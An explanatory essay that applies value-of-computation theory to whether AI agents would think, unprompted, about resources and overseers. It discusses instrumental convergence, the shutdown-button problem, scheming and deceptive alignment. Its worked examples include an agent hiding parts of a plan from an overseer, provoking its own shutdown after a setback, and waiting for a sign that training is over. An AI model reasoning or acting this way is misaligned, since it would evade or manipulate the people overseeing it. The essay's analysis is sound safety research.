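# Whether goal-directed AI agents think unprompted about resources and overseers

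## How an agent can choose what to think about

Thinking takes time and effort, so an agent that has to act before working everything out must also settle, deliberately or not, what to think about. *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015), a review of work on this problem in computer science, psychology and neuroscience, describes a driver on the way to an important presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead, with the last exit before it seconds away. The driver can decide at once based on what is visible, try to picture the next few miles of each route, stop thinking about the presentation to attend to the road, or pull over and think in safety. Besides choosing a route, the driver has to choose how long to think, how far ahead to plan, and what to think about.

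An artificial agent also faces these inner choices if it has any freedom in how it uses its computation. An agent here is a system that acts to achieve goals. At present that usually means a language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text, working through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its user sets the task, but usually nobody sets the subjects it thinks about along the way, and the question is which ones it will choose.

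The two subjects that matter most are resources and overseers. An agent might think about how to get more resources, such as computing power, money or access to other systems. Its overseers are any people or systems able to check, correct or stop it, and it might think about what they are likely to do. These thoughts are unprompted if neither the task nor the instructions mention the subject. The agent could have an ordinary reason for them, such as that the answer would help with the task, but the people relying on it would still want to know that it was thinking about the subject.

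### What a piece of thinking is worth

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea of putting a value on thinking to 1968, when James Matheson applied the economics of information to the planning of analysis itself, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed something similar for chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into working programs in the late 1980s. Their 1989 paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step in a program's search through possible moves as a decision "in the same sense as actions in the world". Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, gives a practical reason for this view, which is that thinking and acting may use the same time and energy. For example, a robot that spends a minute planning its route has a minute less to drive it.

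The usual word for the computation an agent carries out before it acts is deliberation. In this theory deliberation has no worth of its own. It earns its keep by improving what the agent then does, and the value of computation measures the improvement net of the cost. In its simplest form, for a piece of thinking *c*, it is

VOC(c) = E[ maxₐ U(a | b′) ] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

*b* stands for the agent's present beliefs, *b′* for its beliefs after the thinking, and U(a | b) for how well the agent expects to do if it takes action *a*, given beliefs *b*. The first term is the value of the best choice after the thinking. It is an expectation, E, over the possible conclusions, because the agent cannot know beforehand which one it will reach. We then subtract the value of the best choice available now and a penalty for the thinking.

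Readers can check the formula by hand with a small example from Hay and colleagues. An agent must take one of three options. The first is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and the second either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. The agent already knows what the third is worth. It can think through the first or second option to learn its true worth, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total.

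If the third option is worth 0, the agent expects the second to be best, with an average value of 1. Thinking about the first has an even chance of revealing that it is worth 1.5, in which case the agent switches and gains 0.5, so this thinking is worth 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Thinking about the second is worth −0.2, because the agent would still choose it after the bad result, 0.25. If the third option is instead worth 1, thinking about the first is still worth 0.05, but thinking about the second becomes the better use of effort. After a bad result, the agent can now switch to the third option and gain 0.75, so this thinking is worth 0.375 − 0.2 = 0.175.

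The second option was the same in both cases, but the agent gained something else to do if the news was bad. An agent therefore cannot rank subjects once and for all by how uncertain or important they are, because the value of thinking about one depends on what the agent could do with the answer. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a student's summary of Russell and Wefald's later book on the subject, lists two conditions under which an agent should skip a computation: the time it takes outweighs the gain, or the result cannot make a difference.

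The formula also gives a rule for when to stop computing. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper from around 1990 that went online much later, Russell (2013) proposes that a program keep doing the computation with the highest net value until none has positive value, then take the move that looks best. He tested the rule in an Othello program against a standard search that looked six moves ahead and judged positions the same way. His program won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions to the other's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to say much about playing strength, but a sixtyfold saving in effort is unlikely to be due to luck. Gershman and colleagues describe a medical program that used the same rule in respiratory emergencies, where delay could harm the patient. The program kept narrowing its estimate of the patient's condition and recommended a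 treatment when the expected value of further computation fell to zero.

### Deliberation as a sequence of decisions

The simple formula can mislead because it treats each piece of thinking as though it were the last. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Each simulation she runs gives a noisy estimate of the damage to one city. One simulation may be too weak to change any decision, in which case the simple formula gives it a negative value and she stops, even though two or three together might have shown that a city was safe. The full value of computation therefore counts the improvement the agent can expect if it does this piece of thinking and then continues as well as possible, minus a penalty for all the computation involved.

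Working that out requires treating deliberation as a sequence of decisions. The standard model for this is the metalevel decision process, where "metalevel" means that the decisions are about thinking rather than the outside world. The states are the agent's beliefs. In the tornado case, these are a probability distribution for each city over how likely serious damage is. The actions are computations, such as running one more simulation for a particular city. Each computation carries a penalty and updates the agent's beliefs. One special action ends deliberation, and its reward is the expected value of the best outward choice given the agent's current beliefs. A solution is a policy, which specifies for every belief state either the next computation to run or that the agent should stop.

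The outward choice can be a series of decisions rather than a single act. In that case, Callaway and colleagues define the agent's utility as the sum of the rewards it expects from all of them, so a thought can be worthwhile because it helps with decisions long after the one that prompted it. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) makes a related point about human learning, that information is more valuable the more often one can use it later.

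The other feature is a limit on how much thinking can be worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that, when every computation reduces utility by the same amount, the average number that the best policy performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by that amount. The value of perfect information is how much the choice would improve, on average, if the agent knew the true worth of every option before choosing. If that value is 0.5 and each computation reduces utility by 0.01, the best policy performs at most fifty computations on average. It can perform more in a particular case. In one of their examples, the evidence for and against an option can keep cancelling out, so the best policy has some small chance of continuing past any given number of computations.

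### The unlimited reasoner and the ideal planner

If the time and resources needed for each computation fall towards zero, that limit rises without bound. An agent that needs none is an unlimited reasoner. Further thinking never lowers the expected utility of its choice, because it can always keep the choice it would have made anyway, so it has no reason to leave any subject out. Griffiths compares the two conceptions of rationality. The classical agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, and its formula has no term for thinking. The limited agent picks the computation that maximises the expected utility of the resulting action, minus the utility lost to the time and resources the computation uses.

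An unlimited reasoner would think about its overseers, but also about irrelevant things such as the weather on Neptune, so its behavior doesn't show what a real agent would choose to think about. Such a reasoner also can't exist in any environment of interest. Choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, and the best moment to act may pass in the meantime (Russell and Subramanian, 1995, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

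The more useful standard is the ideal planner, an agent with limited computation that always does whichever thinking has the highest value of computation and stops when no thinking has positive value. Because thinking about one subject leaves less time for others, the ideal planner thinks about an overseer only when doing so has a higher value of computation than thinking about the task.

The ideal planner is also an idealisation, though a less extreme one. Someone has to calculate the value of each computation, and an agent that does this itself uses up the resource it is trying to save. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing what to compute is often harder than the original problem. They propose looking for the best program for a given machine and environment, rather than the best sequence of thoughts in each situation. Such a program can choose computations well without working out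 how to do so each time. Gershman and colleagues likewise allow that an agent may regulate its thinking by reflecting on the spot or by following policies computed in advance.

Learning is one way to get such a policy. Callaway and colleagues built a system that estimates the value of a computation from a few easily calculated quantities, including the benefit of deciding immediately after this one computation and the benefit of perfect information. A search procedure then adjusts the weight of each quantity according to how much reward the system earns. On the question of when to stop deliberating about a yes-or-no prediction, the learned policy came within 5.19 per cent of the best possible one for every penalty per computation they tried. It did about 20 per cent better on average than the rule that treats each computation as the last. These are toy problems, with at most 29 computations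 before the agent must answer, but they show that training can produce near-ideal selection of computations. However, the designers had already built in an explicit estimate of each computation's value, so training only had to tune it.

### How a reasoning model comes to think about something

A language model has no such built-in estimate. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of the likely ones. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of thought, or working text for its own use, before it answers. Everything it writes becomes part of the input for the next step, so an early remark can affect everything after it. Such a model "chooses" to think about a subject when words that open the subject become likely and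 the software draws them. It stops deliberating in the same way, by producing the marker that closes its chain of thought.

These probabilities come from training, which for a reasoning model has at least two stages. In the first, the network learns to predict very large amounts of existing text, mostly written by people, and so learns the kinds of things people write when they work through a problem. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores them. The grader may be a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on code, or another model that judges the quality of the work. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make text like that in high-scoring attempts more probable and text like that in low-scoring attempts less probable. The chain of thought is part of the attempt, so thoughts that came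 before a high score also become more probable, whether or not each one contributed to it. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can use them to compare how the model reasoned at different points.

This process doesn't require anyone to write down the value of a thought, or any separate part of the finished network to compute it. If training rewards success and also limits how much the model may write, wasteful thinking tends to lower the model's score, and the network may still come to behave as though it weighed the benefit of a thought against the resources it uses. How closely existing models approach this has to be measured. Every token uses electricity and time, but the company running the model bears that expense. Unlike the cost term in the formula, this expense affects what the model writes only to the extent that training or a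 length limit makes it do so.

A line such as "will anyone review this change?" in a chain of thought can have more than one origin, and the words alone are not enough to identify which. An ideal planner would ask the question because the expected benefit of an answer outweighed the effort of finding it. A trained model might produce the line for a similar reason, because similar lines preceded high scores in training, or because programmers often write such things.

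### Questions that help with almost any goal

The focus on resources and overseers comes from an older argument about goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted", because doing so serves nearly any goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which a wide range of intelligent agents can be expected to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims are useful for so many final goals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists these resources in their most general form as time, space, matter and free energy.

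The instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents would pursue, but it also suggests that there are instrumental questions, whose answers help with many different goals. An agent designing a bridge and an agent managing a share portfolio have little else in common to think about, but both could benefit from knowing how to get more computing power or what an overseer will permit. Such a question may still not be worth considering at a given moment, because an agent can do only a limited amount of thinking and has its current task to finish.

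## The case that a goal-directed agent raises these questions by itself

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a program whose makers give it only a definition of success and let it search for a solution. If the program is sophisticated enough, it may also plan the search itself, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how best to use the available computing power. In doing so, it may find a plan that begins with getting more computing power and removing anyone who might interrupt. Its makers never mentioned either subject, and the program arrived at both because it was looking for a better way to search. The writer Gwern quotes this passage in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and calls the process "planning how to plan".

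The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has goals that reach beyond the step it is working on.
2. It selects its thinking by how useful it expects each thought to be for those goals.
3. Answers about resources and overseers bear on many of its decisions.
4. Therefore, it will think about resources and overseers unprompted.

The premises do not quite guarantee the conclusion, because thinking about a question that bears on many decisions may still have a lower value of computation than thinking about the task itself. The two values depend on the agent, so the argument can hold for some agents and not others.

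### Goals that reach past the current step

Much existing software seems to have no goals. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell suggested in 2011 that advanced AI might stay that way. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. He called such a system a tool. A tool works out which action would score highest and reports the result to a person, whereas an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to trick its user, because it is not trying to bring anything about.

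Gwern's reply is partly economic. A person who has to approve each step slows the system down. If that person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the rest of the system can never make those decisions more than twice as fast. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same dispute, considers a tool that looks for the best plan for using its controller's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them, so the best plan will probably rely heavily on it.

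Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing proponents of the argument, claim that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They make this claim in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers are also trying to build agents because their customers want them.

All this makes it likely that people will build systems that pursue a task over many steps, as they now do. It gives less support to the idea that these systems will have goals that outlast the task. An agent with a week-long task has a reason to care whether someone stops it before it finishes, but it may have no use for computing power that arrives the following month.

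### Choosing thoughts by their usefulness

Gwern collects evidence that systems do better when they choose what to compute. Some neural networks learn which parts of an input to focus on, or how many steps of computation to use on it. Others learn faster by selecting the most useful training examples. In a toy problem Gwern cites from a 2010 review, the number of examples a learner needs to reach an error rate of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε if the examples are random, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them.

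A learner that has to find a cut-off point on a scale, to within a thousandth of the scale's length, needs on the order of a thousand random examples. If it instead always asks about the midpoint of the stretch still in doubt, each answer halves that stretch, so ten examples are enough.

These savings come from asking better questions about the task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same ability extends to overseers. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an online post that reproduces parts of their book's supplement, calls an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it. They say that solving hard problems means finding ways round obstacles, and that the same type of thinking produces both clever technical solutions and ways round a developer's restrictions. An agent that has learned to look for obstacles to its goal has no general reason to stop looking when the obstacle is a person.

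This argument is more convincing for an obstacle that the agent has already met. If an overseer blocks a command, the block is part of the problem the agent is working on, so the agent needs no special foresight to think about it. But if the overseer has not yet interfered, the agent has to think of the obstacle before it can look for a way round it, and the expected benefit has to justify considering the obstacle at all.

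### Why resources help with so many goals

*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the reference site Arbital, states the idea more exactly than Omohundro and Bostrom did. It divides an agent's possible strategies into two groups, such as those that acquire computing power and those that do not. If the best strategy is in the first group for most goals that can be described compactly, acquiring computing power is a convergent strategy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the idea to argue that AI agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over humans.

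Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a result about resources in a simple model. Their universe consists of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent cares only about the final state, which it scores by adding up a separate score for each region:

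U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent always follows a strategy with the highest possible total. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent often will not leave such a region alone. Some regions offer what they call a cheap lunch, a series of actions that gives back all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make and later return more. If the agent can carry out a cheap lunch using resources that its best strategy leaves idle, at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region. If the new resources also let the agent reach a better outcome elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.

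This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach elsewhere without the region's resources, *u\** the best total it can reach elsewhere with them, and Δ the most that the region's own state could change its score. Every optimal strategy takes resources from the region whenever *u\** > *u* + Δ. For example, if *u* is 10, *u\** is 14 and Δ is 3, the agent will take them. If Δ is 5, the theorem no longer applies and the agent might leave the region alone.

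Their illustration is a universe in which each region is a row of *m* cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. At each step the agent can burn one 0 or 1 in a region, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in one region, which it doesn't care about. As long as the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in that region, or all but one. If the agent cares about the region too, it sets the cells to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, it destroys whatever pattern someone else might have wanted there.

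The model supports the premise that resources bear on many decisions, but it cannot show that an agent would think about them, because its agent receives the optimal strategy without having to look for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the results may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm would find. They also suggest that a version with limited agents might reveal new incentives, such as acquiring computing power or learning logical truths that are hard to compute. An unlimited reasoner has no use for either, but an agent without enough computing power to think about everything has a reason to think about computing power.

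Overseers fit the model less well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent the agent's "death" only crudely, as certain regions entering states after which the agent's actions have no effect. The value of thinking about an overseer is easier to see in a smaller example.

### Three questions compared

An agent has a plan that is worth 100 if the agent finishes it and nothing if an overseer stops it. The overseer has a 0.2 chance of stopping it, so the plan's expected value is 80. Before acting, the agent can think about a detail of the task, about what makes the overseer stop plans, or about how to get more computing power. Thinking about any one of these subtracts 1 from the expected value.

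| Question | Chance of a useful answer | Effect of a useful answer | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of the task | 0.5 | Adds 4 to the finished plan | 0.5 × 4 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 |
| What makes the overseer stop plans | 0.5 | Gives an equally good plan with a 0.05 chance of a stop | 0.5 × (95 − 80) − 1 = 6.5 |
| More computing power, one task | 0.1 | Adds 20 to the finished plan | 0.1 × 20 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 |
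| More computing power, ten tasks | 0.1 | Adds 20 to each finished plan | 10 × 0.1 × 20 × 0.8 − 1 = 15 |

If only the present task matters, an ideal planner thinks about the overseer first. Working out a detail of the task adds a little to the plan's value, and that addition is lost if the overseer stops the plan, so the calculation multiplies it by 0.8, the chance that the overseer doesn't. Answering the question about the overseer protects the plan's entire value. It also makes other thinking more worthwhile. Once the agent has the safer plan, the value of working out the same task detail rises from 0.6 to 0.5 × 4 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9.

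The ranking depends on how likely the original plan is to be stopped. If that risk were only 0.07, the overseer question would only just be worth considering, and the task detail would be the better subject at any risk below about 0.087. An agent doing routine work that its overseers almost never interrupt would therefore do better to think about the work. At the original risk of 0.2, the overseer question is the better subject as long as the agent's chance of finding an answer is above about 0.11.

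Whether computing power is worth thinking about depends on how far the agent's goals reach. It is a poor subject for one task but a good one for ten, because the agent thinks once and benefits on every task. If the agent's goals end with the present task, the benefits to the other nine do not count and the value falls back to 0.6. Knowledge about the overseer may also carry over. If it reduces the risk equally on all ten tasks, its value is 10 × 7.5 − 1 = 74, far above that of computing power. It could remain the more valuable subject even if the agent's estimates were considerably wrong.

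### When the question about the overseer is worth nothing

An agent gains nothing from thinking about its overseer if its conclusions can't change what it does. This is true, for example, if only one plan is workable or if the overseer stops one plan in five at random. The agent also gains nothing if its instructions already include the overseer's rule for stopping plans.

The agent also has to understand its own situation well enough to see how resources and overseers affect its goal. It will consider more computing power useful only if it represents itself as a program running on hardware, and it will consider an overseer relevant only if it recognises that someone could switch that hardware off. A system could know a great deal about chemistry or law without representing itself at all.

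The agent also might not mind being stopped. In the example, a stopped plan was worth nothing. If the agent instead assigns being stopped some value *s*, the overseer question is worth 6.5 − 0.075*s*, which reaches zero when *s* is about 87. When *s* is 100, the agent values finishing and being stopped equally, so learning about the overseer would waste effort.

It is hard to keep an agent from thinking about its overseers by making it indifferent to shutdown. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces material in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with one set of goals for normal operation and another, such as shutting down cleanly, that takes over when someone presses a button. If the designers scale the two so that the AI expects the same score from each, it has no reason to encourage or prevent the press. This balance lasts only a moment, because the AI's prospects change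 as it works. After a setback, the AI expects a lower score from normal operation than from shutdown, so it has a reason to get someone to press the button.

In the example, suppose that a stop is worth 100 and that a setback reduces the finished plan from 100 to 60. With a 0.2 chance of a stop, the plan is now worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68. If thinking about the overseer has a 0.5 chance of revealing a sure way to provoke a stop, it is worth 0.5 × (100 − 68) − 1 = 15. Such thinking was worthless before the setback, and it is now worth more than it was to the agent that wanted to avoid a stop. Yudkowsky and Soares report that mathematicians at several workshops found no good solution. However, the difficulty applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and an agent that simply follows a rule about the button might not face it.

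Where the overseer question has value, the calculation doesn't show what the agent will do with the answer. The agent could lower the chance that its plan is stopped from 0.2 to 0.05 by removing the part the overseer objected to or by hiding it, and the result in the formula would be the same. A programming agent that wonders who has to approve a change may be about to ask for approval or to try to avoid review. Anyone reading the agent's chain of thought needs to see what it does next before treating the question as a bad sign.

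### Objections to instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown, and represents those desires by a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be. Gallow then draws such a function at random, specifies a decision, and asks whether the agent is more likely to choose one act than chance would suggest. The agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, better cognition, new technology or resources.

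Gallow also points out that a resource can be useful to *have* without being rational to *pursue*, a distinction that discussions of incentives often overlook. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but the time it would take and the risk of failure make trying to become one unattractive. This is a strong objection to predictions of what an agent will do, but a weaker one to predictions of what it will think about. Unless the agent already knows that a pursuit isn't worthwhile, it may have to think to find out. In the example, thinking about computing power was worthwhile even though it had only a 0.1 chance of leading anywhere. If agents follow this pattern, they will think about acquiring resources much more often than they try to acquire them.

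Gallow's first formal result also supports this case. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Agents with different desires can therefore act differently, but even agents with opposite aims can need the same information. Gallow mentions an agent whose only goal is to destroy itself. If it can do so immediately, it has little to think about. But if an overseer controls the off switch, the agent has as much reason as one that wants to keep running to learn what makes the overseer use it.

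This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Gallow points out that if one defines power as an ability with no downsides, power is useful by definition, but only in the way that free birthday candles are useful. An answer about an overseer would be useful in the same weak sense if it took no effort to get, but a limited agent has to use some of its time or computation to get one.

Some formal work, including that of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, treats resources as a way to have more options, and in their model extra options never do harm. One of Gallow's replies is that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, so an agent can rationally prefer fewer. A defender of the thesis could answer that the agent can ignore the extra options, but deciding which to ignore also takes thought. Computing power is something of an exception, since it adds options and also makes it easier to choose among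 them.

The other main disagreement is over which goals to count. Gallow considers every possible assignment of numbers to worlds. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* considers only goals that a system can evaluate in a realistic time and that are regular enough for it to find good strategies with realistic computing power. A random function over all possible worlds will usually have no pattern that a real planner could exploit, so the narrower set is a better guide to agents that someone might build. It still includes small, short-lived goals, such as Gallow's example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to accumulate resources, or even to think about them, would delay the milk, so short goals weaken the case for the thoughts as much as for the actions. Gallow also grants that training an agent for a task may make it likely to want to do that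 task, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. For trained systems, the range of tasks that developers choose may matter more than either set of possible goals.

An older objection is that cooperation is a convergent strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute it to Waser and to Hall, who expected intelligent machines to behave ethically because trade would benefit them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only while it gains more by trading than by taking, which may not be true of an agent much more powerful than the people it deals with. Who is right matters a great deal to those people, but the agent would think about much the same things either way, because it needs to know what people will accept in a trade or what they could stop it from taking.

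Some commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* challenge the premise that an agent chooses what to think about by how useful it expects the thinking to be. One objects that the standard theory of expected utility ignores the resources that computation uses, and notes that evolution has optimised animals for a very long time without producing any that fit the theory well. Another says that people and language models often follow rules, or patterns of action triggered by a particular context. A defender compares the theory to Newton's account of gravity, which still makes good predictions even though it is not fully correct. The critic answers that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, but nobody has a comparable rule for when a real agent will behave like a utility maximiser.

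The value of computation addresses the objection about free computation, because it weighs the benefit of each thought against the computation it uses. It does not address the objection about patterns. An agent whose thoughts are triggered by context may ask about its overseer when the answer is useless, and fail to ask when the answer would be very useful.

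## The case that the cost of thinking keeps an agent on its task

In the worked example of three questions, thinking about the overseer was valuable largely because the overseer stopped one plan in five. In most work, though, such as translating a contract or repairing a broken program, an agent will usually finish without anyone interfering and without running out of computing power, so thinking about overseers or resources takes effort and changes nothing. People who expect agents to stay on their tasks can accept the same formula as people who don't, but they think the answers will be useful so seldom that the thinking will rarely be worth the effort.

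### Optimising for a bounded task

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI can take the form of many services that each perform some task, rather than a single agent with its own plans for the world. He disputes the common assumption that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous, because optimising a system for one task tends to take away its ability to do others. A race car, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation program won't plan a route for a vehicle, because route planning would take up capacity without improving the translations.

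The argument depends on what the developers optimise for. The objective has to be bounded in space, time and scope, so that distant effects add nothing to the score. It also has to penalise the use of resources and any unintended effects on people. Drexler suggests that developers could set the penalty on computation to shape the system, even if it doesn't match the real price. He writes that the optimised parts of an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A system built to save effort may also lack the information it would need to plan something harmful.

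Language models fit this description only in part. Developers train one model to translate, plan routes and write code, so the abilities that Drexler expected optimisation to exclude are useful for some of its tasks. A model that can explain how companies review code can also think about the subject when nobody asks. Optimisation can still limit how the model uses computation during a particular task, but even then Drexler's more careful statement does not rule out such thoughts. He writes that a trained system might perform unknown tasks, though not ones that both use a lot of computation and are irrelevant to its objectives. A single line wondering who will review a change uses little computation, and thinking about the reviewer is relevant if the reviewer decides whether the work succeeds.

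### Solving a problem by any means

Drexler's boundary is in the objective that developers optimise, but the trained system may have learned a different one. Suppose developers reward an AI for solving maths problems, and during training it can only think about the problems and never has a chance to seize resources. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether the AI's goal would then be to get the problems solved by any means that works or to solve them by thinking. Both goals would earn the same reward in training, but a scheme to take over more computers would be useful for the first goal but is outside the scope of the second.

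Ngo gives the example of getting a coffee. Ordering ten coffees would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but people may never consider it, even if they can spare the money, because they think of their goal as getting a coffee rather than maximising the probability of having one. He finds this kind of goal more natural for an AI that manages one factory or works on one problem, though he is unsure which kind training will produce by default. He also gives reasons to expect larger goals. Some people try to influence the whole world even though humans evolved in a much more limited setting, and developers want AI systems for jobs that involve distant consequences, such as running a company.

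One reply to Ngo is that his two mathematicians want the same thing and differ only in how agentic they are, since the one that seizes computers considers a wider range of plans. This disagreement matters little for what an agent thinks about. On either account, the idea of seizing computers never occurs to the narrower agent, so it doesn't have to reject the idea as too much effort.

### The extra reasoning that scheming takes

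Even if training does produce an agent with larger goals, the effort of thinking about them could count against it. Carlsmith examines this possibility in a 2023 report on scheming, by which he means performing well in training in order to gain power later. A scheming model has more to think about than one whose only goal is to do what training rewards. The schemer has to work out that good performance serves its purpose and keep checking whether it is time to try to escape. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage and keep its cover stories consistent.

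Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a model needs to work out that performing well serves its purpose. He imagines a network that can perform just under 10,000 steps of computation in sequence on each input. If this reasoning takes at least ten steps, and the model can't start its task until it has finished, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He expects checking for a chance to escape to take much more, at least for models only somewhat better than people, because overseers can set traps. He compares it to planning a theft in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into crime. A model that waits too long to escape gives people time to improve their safeguards, but one that thinks too much about escaping does worse at its task, and training then discourages that thinking.

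Scheming may have an advantage in simplicity that makes up for the extra thinking it requires. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argues that a network that directly pursues what its developers want must contain a description of it, which may be complicated. A deceptive network can have any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and use its general knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want each time it runs. This takes less description but more computation. Hubinger has some hope that the extra computation will make deception less likely, but not much. Developers build larger networks because networks that can use more computation perform better, and in a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that fitted their training examples did worst on new ones.

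The experiment varied the size of the network, which is only a stand-in for how long a model thinks. Carlsmith also reports Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit their training data in the way the argument requires. Carlsmith's own rough figures favour the opposite conclusion to Hubinger's. Describing a more complicated goal might take 0.0001 per cent of a large network's parameters, while scheming would use 0.1 per cent of its computation. But he thinks both could easily be too small to matter if training has much slack, meaning that it doesn't optimise very hard. The space a model gets for its chain of thought, or the point at which developers stop training, could matter more.

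*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 post that disagrees with Hubinger about speed, argues that storing a useful fact probably takes a network less computation than working it out again in every episode (one attempt at a task), because working it out means considering several candidates. If so, a network that has stored what its developers want has an advantage over one that must work out each time why it should care. The post also describes a deceptive network that stores the developers' aim too and only checks for a sign that training is over, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor during training. This network needs only slightly more computation and a slightly longer description than an honest one. The post concludes that training would still favour the honest network. However, slack could hide such a small difference.

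### A break-even calculation

Checking for a sign takes so much less computation than constant deliberation that it can change whether the thinking is worthwhile. Suppose an agent spends 2 per cent of its computation in every episode on instrumental questions, which lowers the episode's value by 2 per cent, and the answers are useful in one episode in 1,000. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent loses 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 episodes' worth of value, so the thinking is worthwhile only if the one useful answer is worth more than 20 episodes.

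Thinking constantly about an overseer can be worthwhile only for an agent that cares about what happens in later episodes. If an agent's goals end with the current episode, the overseer can take away at most that episode by stopping it, which is too little to justify the constant thinking.

Now suppose the agent thinks about these questions only when it meets a cue, such as a refused permission or a warning that its computing budget is nearly gone. The cue appears in 1 per cent of episodes, including every episode in which an answer would be useful. Over 1,000 episodes the agent does this thinking ten times, which uses up 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 of an episode's value. The thinking is worthwhile if the useful answer gains the agent more than that, and even an agent with no interest in the future could gain that much by keeping its present task going.

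The general rule is that the thinking breaks even when

G = fk / p

where *G* is the payoff from a useful answer, *f* the fraction of episodes in which the agent does the thinking, *k* its price and *p* the fraction of episodes in which it pays off. The agent measures both *G* and *k* in episodes' worth of value.

The cue has to be reliable. If it appears in only half of the episodes in which an answer would help, the threshold doubles to 0.4. It also has to be easy to notice, because the agent must look for it in every episode. If looking took 0.1 per cent of an episode, as in Carlsmith's estimate for a different piece of reasoning, the total effort would add up to a whole episode's value and raise the threshold from 0.2 to 1.2. An agent that cares only about the present episode could not meet that threshold. A refused permission should be much easier to notice, since the agent has to read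 the message anyway. Telling a real opportunity from a trap would take more effort.

If thinking has a cost, instrumental thinking should therefore be rare, but not absent, and should follow cues. It still counts as unprompted if the cue comes up in the course of the work. It would be easy to miss. If cues led to it in 1 per cent of episodes, someone who read the chains of thought from 100 randomly chosen episodes would have about a 37 per cent chance of finding none.

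### What lowers the threshold

An agent can reuse an answer it has already worked out if its memory lasts from one episode to the next. Suppose it spends a whole episode studying what its overseer permits, and copies of it then have the result available in 10,000 other episodes. If the answer is useful in one of every 1,000 episodes, it helps ten times, and each use needs to be worth only a tenth of an episode to justify the time spent. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* acknowledges that this kind of memory may remove the pressure for speed altogether, since the time a thought takes is spread over all the other episodes, and recommends that developers avoid such memory.

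A stored conclusion about what an overseer usually permits may stay true for months, but an agent has to check again to know whether the overseer is watching now. Storing conclusions could even work against a scheming model. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that once a model has stored the conclusion that it should do well in training, training might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. The model would then keep behaving well and have no ulterior motive to think about.

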